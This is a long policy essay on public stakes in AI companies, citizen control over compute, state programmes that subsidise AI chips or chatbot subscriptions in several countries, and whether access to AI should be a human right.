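If the public owns a share s of companies worth V, the fund pays out a fraction r of its value each year, and P people divide the money equally, each person gets

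yearly payment = s × V × r / P.

The table uses a population of 340 million US residents and payout rates of 5%, as in the Sanders bill, and 1%, which is closer to what a company might pay in ordinary dividends. It values OpenAI alone at $852 billion and the large American AI companies together at $14 trillion. The second figure is double the $7 trillion that Sanders's office estimated a half share in them would be worth, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

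| Public stake | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | $1 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,253 | $63 | $13 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 | $21 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 | $206 |

The payments are proportional to the companies' valuations, which may be too high. Investors would probably pay less for a company if a commission held half its votes and could put other goals ahead of profit.

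It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Sanders's office promises everyone more than $1,000 a year, which matches the table and would cost about $350 billion. The bill authorises Congress to spend that much from the fund but says that no payout shall require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the private owners of the other half would receive the same amount as the fund. The companies are unlikely to do that while they are spending heavily on data centres. In the early years, the fund would have to either pay out much less or sell some shares anyway, which would reduce the public's control.

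Families couldn't count on a steady amount either. The bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. The fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

None of these sums would replace a wage. For a 50% stake to pay every resident $20,000 a year at the 5% rate, the companies would have to be worth $272 trillion, about 19 times the assumed figure. The opinion post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that a 5% stake would make people who lose their jobs dependent on the success of the companies that displaced them. This is a good argument against replacing unemployment insurance or other support with the stake, but a weaker one against having both, since the stake would pay most if AI companies took over much of the economy.

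### How much control each scheme gives people

A fund and a basic income could pay a citizen the same amount. Trammell and Ho think the main difference between such schemes is how much control people get over the capital that produces the money, and they order the proposals accordingly.

Philanthropy gives recipients no control. In Trammell and Ho's version, the owners of the robots make a yearly transfer to everyone else because each owner values the other owners' cooperation, which happens to depend on making the transfer. The owners could end the payments by renegotiating among themselves, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

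Under a basic income, citizens control companies indirectly, by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. This works only for companies that do business in the country. A public wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on how a company is run and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives those votes and dividends directly to citizens, so they don't need the state to act for them. In the most extreme version, each citizen would own physical equipment and have a device to redirect, shut down or destroy it.

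Trammell and Ho admit that a democratic government that votes its shares aggressively may give people more influence than a scheme that spreads shares among millions of owners, few of whom vote. A fund can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Sanders's proposal is an aggressive fund of this type. A 5% stake would carry too few votes to decide much, whoever held it. If Bessent put the shares into Trump Accounts, the result would be a form of universal basic capital for children, though the shares might be non-voting.

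### Losing the strike

People might care about control even if the payments were generous, because a later government could cut them. Trammell and Ho worry that democracy might eventually disappear once robots do all the work. They note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers and governments needed healthy, educated workers. Literacy and city life also made it easier for those workers to organise, and they could strike if the people in power refused them political representation. People living on a basic income could not apply that pressure, because they would have no labour to withhold.

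Trammell and Ho reply that this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour the market does not value much, including the disabled, the destitute and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho attribute these transfers to mutual enforcement among taxpayers. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him comply, and the others keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. Such an arrangement could in principle last indefinitely.

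The elderly are an imperfect precedent, though, because they paid taxes when they were younger and most of the workers who now support them expect to be old one day. If hardly anybody works, recipients will have few such workers to support them. The Gulf monarchies may be a closer comparison, because they fund generous benefits from oil and depend relatively little on their citizens' labour. Those benefits have lasted for decades, but the citizens have little political power. So the transfers may well be safer than the pessimists think, but the worry about democracy remains.

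Individual shares protect people from a government that trims the budget, because confiscating property is harder than reducing a payment. But shares are legal claims, and a government that no longer respects elections could cancel them or ignore the owners' votes. A physical device would keep working even after the courts had stopped protecting its owner, so moving from shares to devices adds much more protection than moving from a state fund to individual shares.

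### Shutdown devices in citizens' hands

Trammell and Ho accept that giving people "kill switches" might sound cartoonish, and that doing it badly would create immense risks for critical infrastructure. They include the idea to show what control over capital would mean if taken to its extreme. If a government broke its promises, people could switch off their machines, as workers once stopped work.

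Dividing up the machines would be difficult. Under the earlier assumption that the United States has 7.5 million H100-equivalents, there is one chip for every 45 residents, so a group would have to share control of each chip. If any member could stop the chip alone, one angry or bribed person could do it. If stopping it took a majority, the group would need a secure way to vote that the government could not block. Shutting down a few chips would make no difference, because the operator could move the work elsewhere, so a shutdown, like a strike, would be effective only if very large numbers of people joined in.

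The devices also create dangers that an ordinary strike does not. Someone who stole the codes could stop thousands of machines at once, including ones that hospitals or power grids depend on. Criminals could threaten owners or buy their codes. A device that could only pause equipment temporarily would avoid much of the harm and still cost the operator money, so there seems to be little reason to let it destroy the equipment. Even then, the devices would protect citizens only if the manufacturer and the state could not override them, which is hard to ensure for any hardware off-switch.

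### When the regulator owns shares

The most common objection to public ownership is that a state with money in AI companies will be reluctant to restrict them. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI's models. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). DeHaven makes a broader objection. The federal government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he thinks it cannot do all this neutrally while it owns part of them.

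The timing of OpenAI's offer adds to the suspicion. Washington had recently slowed the release of new models for safety and security reviews, and in June Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with a government directive. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. The government restricted valuable products when it had no stake in the companies, but it might not have done so if it had owned $700 billion of the industry's shares.

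Experience in other industries is mixed. The post on OpenAI's 5% offer gives two cases in which governments acted against their own revenue. Britain promoted electric cars although it taxes fossil fuels, and governments restrict cigarettes although they tax them heavily. Norway is a stronger example than Britain, since its government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has still used tax breaks to make nearly all new cars electric. But the post also says the Trump administration came to support Intel after taking a stake in it. China's tobacco regulator and state tobacco company are effectively one organisation, and the country's smoking restrictions are weak.

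Norway's electric cars and cigarette taxes are less reassuring examples than they first appear. Norway exports most of its oil, so electric cars at home hardly affect Equinor's sales, and higher cigarette taxes can both reduce smoking and raise revenue. By contrast, a rule that delays a frontier model would directly lower the value of the state's shares. Bans on cigarette advertising are a better comparison, because they reduce sales without bringing in any tax, and many governments passed them anyway. But a handful of examples cannot show how often a financial interest has changed a regulator's decision.

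The larger the public stake, the more residents lose when a safety rule lowers the companies' value. Suppose a rule lowers the value of all the companies in the table by 10%. With a 5% stake, each resident's yearly payment falls by about $10, which few voters would notice. With a 50% stake, it falls by $103, and voters would complain to politicians. The US government already has an interest in the industry's success because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a 5% stake would add to that interest. Unlike tax revenue, shares gain or lose value immediately, even when a company has no profits to tax.

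A state shareholder might also protect its companies from failure or competition. The Decoder reports concern that a government stake makes a bailout of OpenAI more likely. If the state owned part of every leading developer, it would lose money whenever a new rival or a free open-weight model took their customers.

The Sanders bill has safeguards against some of this. It forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, although Congress could still use other money. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for them for five years after leaving, and would have to publish their votes. These rules would make it harder to corrupt a commissioner, but they would not change the incentives of voters who receive a yearly cheque.

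Spreading the fund's investments would help more. If AI companies made up a tenth of its assets, a 10% fall in their value would reduce the fund's value by only 1%, and some of its other companies might gain from the same rule. OpenAI's April proposal for a diversified fund is better in this respect than the 5% stake the company offered three months later. But a diversified fund would own less of each AI developer and have fewer shareholder votes, so it would do little for people who want ownership mainly as a way to control AI.

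## Public programmes that already provide compute or AI access

Governments have already tried small versions of an entitlement. India and the United States let researchers and companies apply for cheap or free time on AI chips. Estonia, Malta and Malaysia give some students or residents free access to paid chatbot plans, and South Korea has been preparing a free service for everyone. None of these programmes promises a lasting share of computing power, but they are the best evidence of how a government would ration an entitlement and how many people would use it.

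### Cheap chips in India

The IndiaAI Mission, which has the largest pool of chips among these programmes, subsidises the rental of AI chips owned by private cloud companies. According to Business Standard, start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities, government agencies and other approved bodies can apply. The subsidy does not cover citizens who only want to ask a chatbot questions.

Cloud companies bid to supply the chips, and by March 2025 the lowest bids averaged ₹115 per GPU-hour, according to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house of parliament. The government pays up to 40% of the bill, so a user with the full subsidy would pay ₹69. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, quoted a similar price of ₹65 (about 70 US cents) in February 2026.

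Start-ups get a larger subsidy if they build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. The state pays their whole compute bill, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. By February 2026 the government had received more than 500 proposals for such models and selected 12 start-ups.

To get compute through the IndiaAI portal, users register, submit documents showing they are eligible, and request a quantity of compute and a subsidy. Officials then approve or refuse each request, and they review large requests more closely.

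In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the IndiaAI Mission's pool had 38,231 GPUs and that the government had approved 190 projects. Government bodies are major users of the scheme, with 78 of these projects, compared with 46 for start-ups and small businesses (NewKerala, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026).

The size of the pool is a poor guide to how much people use it. By June 2025, cloud companies had installed only about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. When the government had allocated just over 34,000 GPUs, it had paid about ₹112 crore (₹1.12 billion) in subsidies. At a subsidy of 40% of ₹115 per GPU-hour, that would cover about 24 million GPU-hours, or one month of full use of those chips. Actual use may be higher if payments lag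 behind it, but full subsidies for foundation models would lower the estimate because the same money would cover fewer hours.

Executives, researchers and cloud experts told Business Standard that cheap compute was an important step but was unlikely to close India's gap in AI capability by itself.

### Donated compute for American researchers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and educators free use of chips, cloud services, datasets and models, typically for 12 months. Federal agencies supply some of these resources and companies donate the rest. According to Granted AI, a website that tracks grants, the pilot has 28 industry partners, including Microsoft, which contributed $20 million in cloud credits. The NSF says the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours. At the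 $2 an hour assumed earlier, that would be worth $2 million.

Demand for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot exceeded supply from the start. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, the NSF announced 35 projects in the first round. Its director said reviewers had judged 50 worthwhile, but the pilot did not yet have the resources for all of them. The NSF has since begun allocating resources monthly. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and a $35 million award will pay for a permanent operations centre. The centre will coordinate the suppliers, run the national portal and train users.

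Nine hundred teams is a good result for a research programme, but tiny for a country of 340 million. The pilot is also more fragile than India's scheme in one respect, because much of its compute comes from companies that can stop donating.

### California's unfunded public cloud

California's SB 53, which also sets reporting duties for frontier developers, calls for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud that would widen access to computing power. So far as the public record shows, the service does not yet exist. The University of California would host it if possible. The law leaves the design to a 14-member consortium, including the rules on who may use it and at what price.

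The consortium cannot form until the legislature funds it, which had not happened by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. An August 2026 copy of California's register of official reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, listed no filing. In Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*, one group asked for donations to write the report itself.

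An entitlement would face the same problem on a larger scale. A legislature can create a programme and then decline to fund it, unless the law also sets aside the money or lets citizens sue for the benefit.

### Chatbots for Estonian schools

Estonia's AI Leap provides a finished AI service instead of computing time. It covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Students use an app that runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education. Estonia's education ministry and university researchers helped adapt it for local schools, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*.

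Estonia's government and a group of technology entrepreneurs set up the programme together. Its budget was initially €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026, according to *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout*. The initial budget works out at about €139 for each of the 23,000 students and teachers in the early plans.

Every student in the chosen grades is eligible, without having to compete for a place. The rollout was slower than planned, and students got access only in late January 2026, several months after their teachers and after a change in the law. In May, Education Minister Kristina Kallas said that about half of the 20,000 students were using the platform and that she expected the rest to join over the summer, according to Fintech Baltic. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia* sets out the next stage, which would add vocational schools and a new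 year of students from September, for a total of 38,000.

### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta comes closest to giving every resident a paid chatbot plan. Anyone aged 14 or over who completes a free online course of about two hours can get a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The University of Malta developed the course with the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), which runs the programme. Participants log in with a national electronic identity, which prevents them from claiming twice.

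The licence falls far short of an entitlement. Under the terms in MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)*, the authority can revoke it and has no obligation to fund a second year, and the holder may not sell, rent or give it away. Altman wants people to be able to resell or donate their share of compute, but a supplier that offers a heavily discounted subscription has a strong reason to forbid both.

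By early July, seven weeks after the launch, more than 29,000 people had registered and 15,839 had finished the course and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). On November 3 the economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. If the two sets of figures are comparable, registrations fell from about 4,000 a week before early July to about 1,250 a week after that.

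After nearly six months, about one in 18 of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents had completed the course. Uptake was very low for a universal benefit, though high for a voluntary government course.

Malaysia has a similar programme, limited to 100,000 subscriptions in 2026. People aged 18 to 30 who complete online courses get three months of access to selected AI tools. The government has promised another 100,000 subscriptions for 2027, according to Lowyat.NET's *Budget 2027*.

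### South Korea's unlimited service

South Korea's plan is the most ambitious because it would cover all citizens and set no limit on tokens. The science ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and the internet company Kakao, to offer AI agents that can make bookings and payments through messaging apps, phone calls and texts. The ministry planned to launch the agents by the end of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*).

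South Korea's government will lend the groups up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and help with their running costs, but it has not disclosed the total cost, according to BOL News' *South Korea to offer free, unlimited AI access to citizens*. Before the ministry chose the companies, Nam (2026) reported doubts about the efficiency of the models and the cost of so many tokens in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*.

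The table supports the doubts by dividing the chips in three of these programmes equally among the whole population, as universal basic compute would. The American chip count is Granted AI's estimate of 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10^18 operations a second) divided by 10^15 operations a second per chip.

| Programme | Chips | Population | One chip's time per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's subsidised pool | 38,231 | 1.45 billion | 2.3 seconds |
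| US research resource | about 3,800 | 340 million | 1 second |
| South Korea's government chips | 512 | 52 million | 0.9 seconds |

The chips differ in speed, with a B200 considerably faster than an H100, but all three shares are far below the 16 seconds a day that everyone on Earth would get from a tenth of the world's chips. If the American resource were shared among only 900 teams, each team would have about four chips around the clock.

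South Korea intends to serve everyone, so the companies will have to supply most of the compute themselves. If they run short, they can slow the service down without imposing a token limit. A legal right to "unlimited" AI would therefore have to guarantee a minimum speed as well as the model's quality.

### Does access lead to use?

Free and cheap AI services had reached far more people in Malta and Estonia than the state programmes did in their first months. Only a small minority of people in Malta took up the offer. GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?* reports that about 46.5% of the population was using generative AI before the programme began. Estonia already had one active ChatGPT account for every four citizens when it signed its agreement in 2025, according to OpenAI.

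People in Malta had to take a course to get the subscription, so low uptake does not prove that they don't want a better chatbot. Kenneth Brincat, who heads the MDIA, calls the subscription a carrot to get people to learn the basics, and says the goal was never to increase use. Estonia's organisers also let teachers and students decide how much to use the app. But if hundreds of thousands of Maltese residents had badly wanted a paid plan worth $240 a year, two hours of lessons would probably not have stopped most of them.

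Schembri called Malta's early results highly positive, but they are counts of registrations and certificates. India and the United States similarly count chips, projects and teams. These figures do not measure whether students learned more, workers earned more or researchers made discoveries they would otherwise have missed. In MaltaCEOs' *Giving free ChatGPT to everyone will not build national capability*, local experts warned before the launch that handing out software licences does not by itself make a country better at using AI.

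Measuring the effect of access would require comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. Estonia made this harder by including every upper secondary school from the start, which was fair to students but left no schools outside the programme for comparison. Malaysia's limit on subscriptions could make a comparison easier. If more people finish the courses than there are subscriptions, the government could allocate the subscriptions by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a year later.

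### What the suppliers gain

Malta has kept its contract with OpenAI secret, saying it contains commercially sensitive information, although Schembri offered to let an opposition politician read it in confidence. Voters can't tell whether the government got a good price. At the retail price of $20 a month, a year's subscriptions for 32,000 people would cost $7.7 million, and the government presumably pays less.

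A bigger worry is that users may be locked in when the free year ends. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) quotes the French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, who compares the deal to the free credits that Amazon and Microsoft used to lock customers into their clouds. If 8,000 of the 32,000 paid to keep ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI would earn about $1.9 million a year from customers it gained through Malta's programme.

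The comparison with cloud computing is somewhat overstated, because a company that builds its software around one cloud may need months to move, while a person can open another chatbot in a minute. Malta's course also teaches responsible use rather than one company's product. Lock-in would become more serious if people stored years of conversations and personal records with one assistant, or if the state built public services around it.

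India's scheme depends less on any one company, because several cloud companies supply the chips. It also offers some evidence that a government can get a better price than individuals can. The average bid of ₹115, about $1.30 in March 2025, was well below the $2 an hour assumed earlier, even before the subsidy. But that average may include cheaper chips than the H100, so the true discount is uncertain. South Korea wants its free service to build demand for domestic AI, so public money will deliberately help Korean companies win customers from foreign ones.

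Suppliers are also willing to subsidise public customers. In December 2026 OpenAI offered California's state and local agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage (*Expanding AI access for California's public servants*). That deal covers government employees rather than residents, but a national entitlement would be worth much more to suppliers, and they would probably offer steep discounts to win it. A government could keep the first contracts short and run its own app between citizens and the model, as Estonia does, so that it could replace the supplier without asking everyone to switch apps.

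## Access to AI as a human right

Malta can end its free AI subscriptions after one year, and California's legislature has never funded the public cloud that state law describes. A human right to AI would be harder to drop, because governments would owe people access and would have to justify withholding it. OpenAI has promoted the idea more than anyone else, but it has never settled what the right would include.

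### Four versions of the claim

Chris Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, gave the fullest corporate version. Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, compares AI to electricity and clean water, and thinks nobody should be shut out of modern life because they cannot pay. His right has six parts:

- Compute: enough data centres, chips and energy to serve everyone.
- Public benefit: government agencies use AI in services such as education and health care.
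- Choice: people can switch products and take their data and preferences with them.
- Literacy: schools and employers teach people to use AI.
- Improvement: the AI that people can use keeps getting more capable.
- Safety: developers test their systems and answer for them, so that users can trust the systems not to deceive or manipulate them.

Lehane thinks everyone should have useful free tools, but he excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". He notes that most of OpenAI's users already have such tools through its free plans. The central promise would therefore require little new from OpenAI. He was making the same case in February 2026, before an AI summit in New Delhi, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Chris Lehane Calls for Right to AI for Responsible Innovation*.

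Altman was more tentative in a September 2025 post about building more AI infrastructure, where he called access to AI "maybe eventually something we consider a fundamental human right", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*. This is a guess about what people will come to believe and does not entitle anyone to AI access.

The "Right to AI" in OpenAI's April 2026 paper is closer to a policy than a right. OpenAI summarises it as treating access to AI as essential infrastructure, which means making AI affordable and widely available and training people to use it. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, a university librarian's close reading, notes that the paper names workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities, and compares access to AI with literacy, electricity and the internet. OpenAI's policy agenda, published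 two months after the paper, supported "affordable access to useful AI" but did not mention a right (OpenAI, 2026).

In August OpenAI paid outsiders to work on the idea. According to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, will draft a practical framework for a Right to AI, and a Brazilian mathematics institute will evaluate the right as part of a study of what researchers need. Both will report in 2027.

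In Manila Bulletin's *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), Anna Mae Lamentillo, a Philippine columnist who founded an AI translation tool for minority languages, describes AI as a universal language machine. It lets a farmer ask about pests in her own language, a deaf job seeker rehearse interviews, and a student whose district has no chemistry teacher learn chemistry. Lamentillo also thinks people need their own AI because banks, employers and governments increasingly use it to judge them. She wants every person to have a guaranteed minimum of affordable, reliable and private AI, with public options in libraries, schools and clinics, and a right to opt out and reach a human.

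Her point about being judged by AI is weaker than her point about language. A chatbot can explain a rejection letter and help a loan applicant write an appeal, but it cannot check a lender's model without the lender's data. The applicant therefore needs a right to information from the lender.

### What a human right requires

People hold human rights because they are human, whereas a law can limit an ordinary legal right to citizens, taxpayers or customers. To be more than an aspiration, a right needs a holder, someone with a duty to fulfil it, a minimum content and a remedy when the duty-bearer fails. In primary education, for example, the child holds the right, the state has the duty, the minimum is free and compulsory schooling, and in many countries a family can go to court if there is no school place.

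A positive right obliges someone to provide a thing, and a negative right forbids others to interfere with having or using it. The four versions are mostly positive. (Some American states have instead passed negative rights, which protect people's use of computing from government restriction.)

Human rights treaties place their duties on states. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights but are not required to supply anything. Under a right to AI, a government would therefore owe people access even if OpenAI ran the service.

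| Version | Holder | Who has the duty | Minimum content | Remedy if access is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane | Everyone | Unclear; he gives tasks to governments and companies | Useful free tools, short of the frontier | None |
| Altman's remark | Everyone, eventually | Nobody | None | None |
| OpenAI's April paper | Everyone, with some groups named | Mainly governments | Affordable access and training | None |
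| Lamentillo | Every person | Mainly public institutions | Affordable, reliable and private AI | None |

All four versions give the right to someone, but none includes a remedy for people who are denied it. Lamentillo asks for remedies "when harms occur", but those are for people whom AI has hurt, so someone whose village has no AI would have nowhere to complain. Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission director who was responsible for fundamental rights, makes a similar complaint about the whole April paper in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*. He calls the April paper's promises "largely unenforceable" and points out that the New Deal reforms OpenAI invokes became binding obligations on companies.

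The cost of a right to AI depends mostly on the minimum access it guarantees. If the United States bought ChatGPT Plus for all 340 million residents at the retail price of $240 a year, it would spend about $82 billion a year. At the GPT-5 token price used earlier, 3,400 words a day for each resident would cost about $1.1 billion a year. Lehane's phrase "useful, free AI tools" could describe either level of access.

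A legislature could fill these gaps by entitling every resident to use an assistant that meets a published standard in each official language. The telecoms regulator would update the standard every year and have the power to hear complaints and fine suppliers. This would create an enforceable right to AI that works like the existing rules on telephone service, and the law would not have to call it a human right.

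### What the treaties cover

Under Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is one, requires more than 170 states to recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The United States, where OpenAI is based, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it has no duty under it.

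In 2020 the committee of experts that monitors the Covenant explained how it interprets Article 15. Its General Comment No. 25 counts vaccines, fertilisers and technological instruments among the benefits of science, so AI models very likely qualify too. States do not have to give everybody every invention, but the committee lists access to applications of science that are critical to health and to other economic, social and cultural rights among their core obligations. A diagnostic model in a clinic without a doctor might meet that standard, but a chatbot that edits emails would not.

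Article 2 of the Covenant requires each state to work towards these rights only as far as its resources allow, so a poor country that cannot yet afford AI for everyone is not in breach if it is making a real effort. Only about thirty states have accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. Article 15 also protects authors' interests in their own work, so novelists whose books were used as training data without payment could cite the same article as people who want cheap access to the resulting model.

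Lamentillo's argument from disability has firmer legal support. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges states to take measures to give disabled people access to information and communications technology on an equal basis with others. If a ministry makes people apply for benefits through an AI assistant that does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader, the applicant has good grounds for complaint in most countries without any new right. But the convention guarantees equality, so it does not oblige a ministry that provides no assistant to anyone else to buy one for disabled people.

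Her argument from language has less support in existing law. International law protects minorities' use of their own languages, but it does not generally entitle a farmer to have the world's agricultural advice translated into her own language. A new right would add the most here, but it would also be expensive to honour properly, because models tend to perform worst in languages with little written text to train on.

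### The precedent of internet access

Sandle (2026), in *Will access to artificial intelligence become a human right?*, traces the debate back to the one over internet access. In January 2012 Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, argued in the New York Times that internet access was not a human right. He wrote that technology enables rights but is not a right itself. People once needed a horse to make a living, but the important right was to make a living, not to have a horse. A law that guarantees a tool may protect the wrong thing when the tool changes. Cerf thought the case was stronger for a civil right, which a legislature grants by statute, and mentioned the American policy of universal telephone service as something close to one.

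Merten Reglitz, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, argued in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020) that people have a human right to internet access. He argues that people can have a human right to a tool if they cannot adequately exercise their other rights without it. So much political debate and organising has moved online that people without internet access cannot use their freedoms of speech and assembly on fair terms, and have little chance of holding international institutions to account. Reglitz concludes that states should provide access to people who cannot afford it, and that nobody should censor it or cut it off arbitrarily.

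Cerf is right that a constitution is a poor place to list products, but his horse example does not help someone who needs the current tool now. If an employer takes applications only online, an unemployed person without a connection gains nothing from being told that she has a right to work rather than a right to broadband. Reglitz at least says when the state should step in.

Courts and legislatures have mostly divided the work between them. Courts have stopped governments from cutting people off:

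- In 2009 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that let an agency disconnect people accused of copyright infringement. It reasoned that freedom of expression now includes access to online services, and that only a judge could take that away.
- In 2019 the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala sided with a student whose college hostel had expelled her over its limits on mobile phones. The court treated internet access as part of her rights to education and privacy.
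- In 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend internet services in Kashmir indefinitely. But it declined to say whether access itself was a fundamental right, and it told officials to review their orders instead of restoring the service. High-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021.

The clearest duty to supply internet access came from ordinary legislation. From July 2010, Finland required designated telecoms companies to offer every home a connection of at least one megabit per second at a reasonable price. The law sets out who is entitled to a connection, who must provide it and the minimum speed, and a regulator enforces it. Households still have to pay for the connection. Finland has since been able to raise the minimum speed without reopening a philosophical argument.

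In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution condemning governments that deliberately disrupt access to information online. The resolution is not binding, and it did not declare internet access a human right, although people often suppose it did.

How far AI follows this precedent depends on how necessary it becomes. *Access to Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) suggests that access to a new technology often starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. By that standard, access to AI is probably not yet a right. About half of Malta's population had not used generative AI before the government's programme began, and they could still vote, work and see a doctor. But AI may already be necessary in some occupations, and it could quickly become more widely necessary if public offices replace their forms and counters with AI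 agents.

The free speech argument is also weaker for AI than for the internet. An internet connection lets a person reach millions of speakers whom the supplier did not choose, whereas a chatbot writes the answers itself and its developer decides how it behaves. If a state guarantees everyone one company's model, that company gains a good deal of influence over what people read, or the state gains it if it runs the model itself. The minimum content of the right would therefore have to include a choice between suppliers, which is one of Lehane's six parts.

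A more basic difficulty is that more than two billion people still have no internet connection, which most AI services require. For them, a right to AI would have to begin with the right to internet access that Cerf and Reglitz argued about.

### A right to shape AI rather than to use it

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), a group of researchers in Montreal, use the same phrase differently. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they define the Right to AI as the entitlement of individuals and communities to shape, criticise and govern the AI systems that affect them. They call this a "power right" and contrast it with existing rights to have an AI decision explained or to contest it, which help individuals only after somebody else has built the system.

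Mushkani and colleagues base their right to AI on the "right to the city", which the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre proposed in 1968. Lefebvre held that residents should shape their city together instead of leaving it to planners and property markets. For AI, Mushkani and colleagues propose local councils, public audits, and data that communities own and manage through bodies such as trusts. Residents would help set a system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable.

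Proponents of a right to AI offer four arguments. The first is the democratic argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI affects who gets a loan or a university place. The second is that models trained on huge datasets can miss the values of minorities, who could correct this if they took part. The third is that a few companies could narrow what whole societies read and believe. The fourth is that the public produced much of the data, so companies that sell the results without returning anything are privatizing a shared resource.

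All this depends on the claim that AI is infrastructure, which the paper defines by its broad impact, its essential role in daily life and its need for collective management. Including collective management in the definition assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove. Private companies own many telephone networks and power grids, and governments regulate them through expert agencies without asking each neighbourhood to set objectives. Calling AI infrastructure supports some public control, but does not show that the control should be local or participatory.

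The paper's ladder of participation is more useful. It adapts a scale that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to separate real power from token consultation. On the bottom rung, which the paper calls the minimal Right to AI, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. Above that are systems that companies run with some user feedback, then systems that governments control and, as an aspiration, systems that citizens control. Lehane's right would put everyone on the bottom rung, because users could choose and switch but would have no part in deciding what a model is for. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* makes the same criticism from a librarian's point of view, objecting that OpenAI wants libraries to hand out access but gives them no role in governance.

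Mushkani and colleagues concede several practical problems. Organisers may invite people to meetings and then ignore them, which critics call "participation-washing". It is hard to decide who represents a mixed community, or what to do when its members' values conflict. In medicine and criminal justice, technical and legal requirements limit what a council could change.

Scale may be the biggest problem. A city council can reasonably decide whether its housing office uses an AI system to rank applicants, because the city buys the system and can refuse it. It has no such control over a general model trained in another country. OpenAI reports a billion users, so one council for every 100,000 users would mean 10,000 councils, each with its own view of how the model should behave. The developer could let each community adjust its own version, but some decisions, such as whether to train the next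 model, have to be the same for everyone.

The data argument is also weaker than it seems, because although a billion people may have produced the data together, each contributed a tiny part, and the algorithms and chips came from others. The argument could justify a tax or a public stake in AI companies at least as well as it could justify a seat on a council.

Like Lehane's proposal, this one makes clear who would hold the legal right but not who would have to fulfil it. It would work best where the buyer is a public body, such as a city. Residents could then have a statutory right to see an audit and vote on the purchase, and a court could cancel a contract that the city signed without consulting them.

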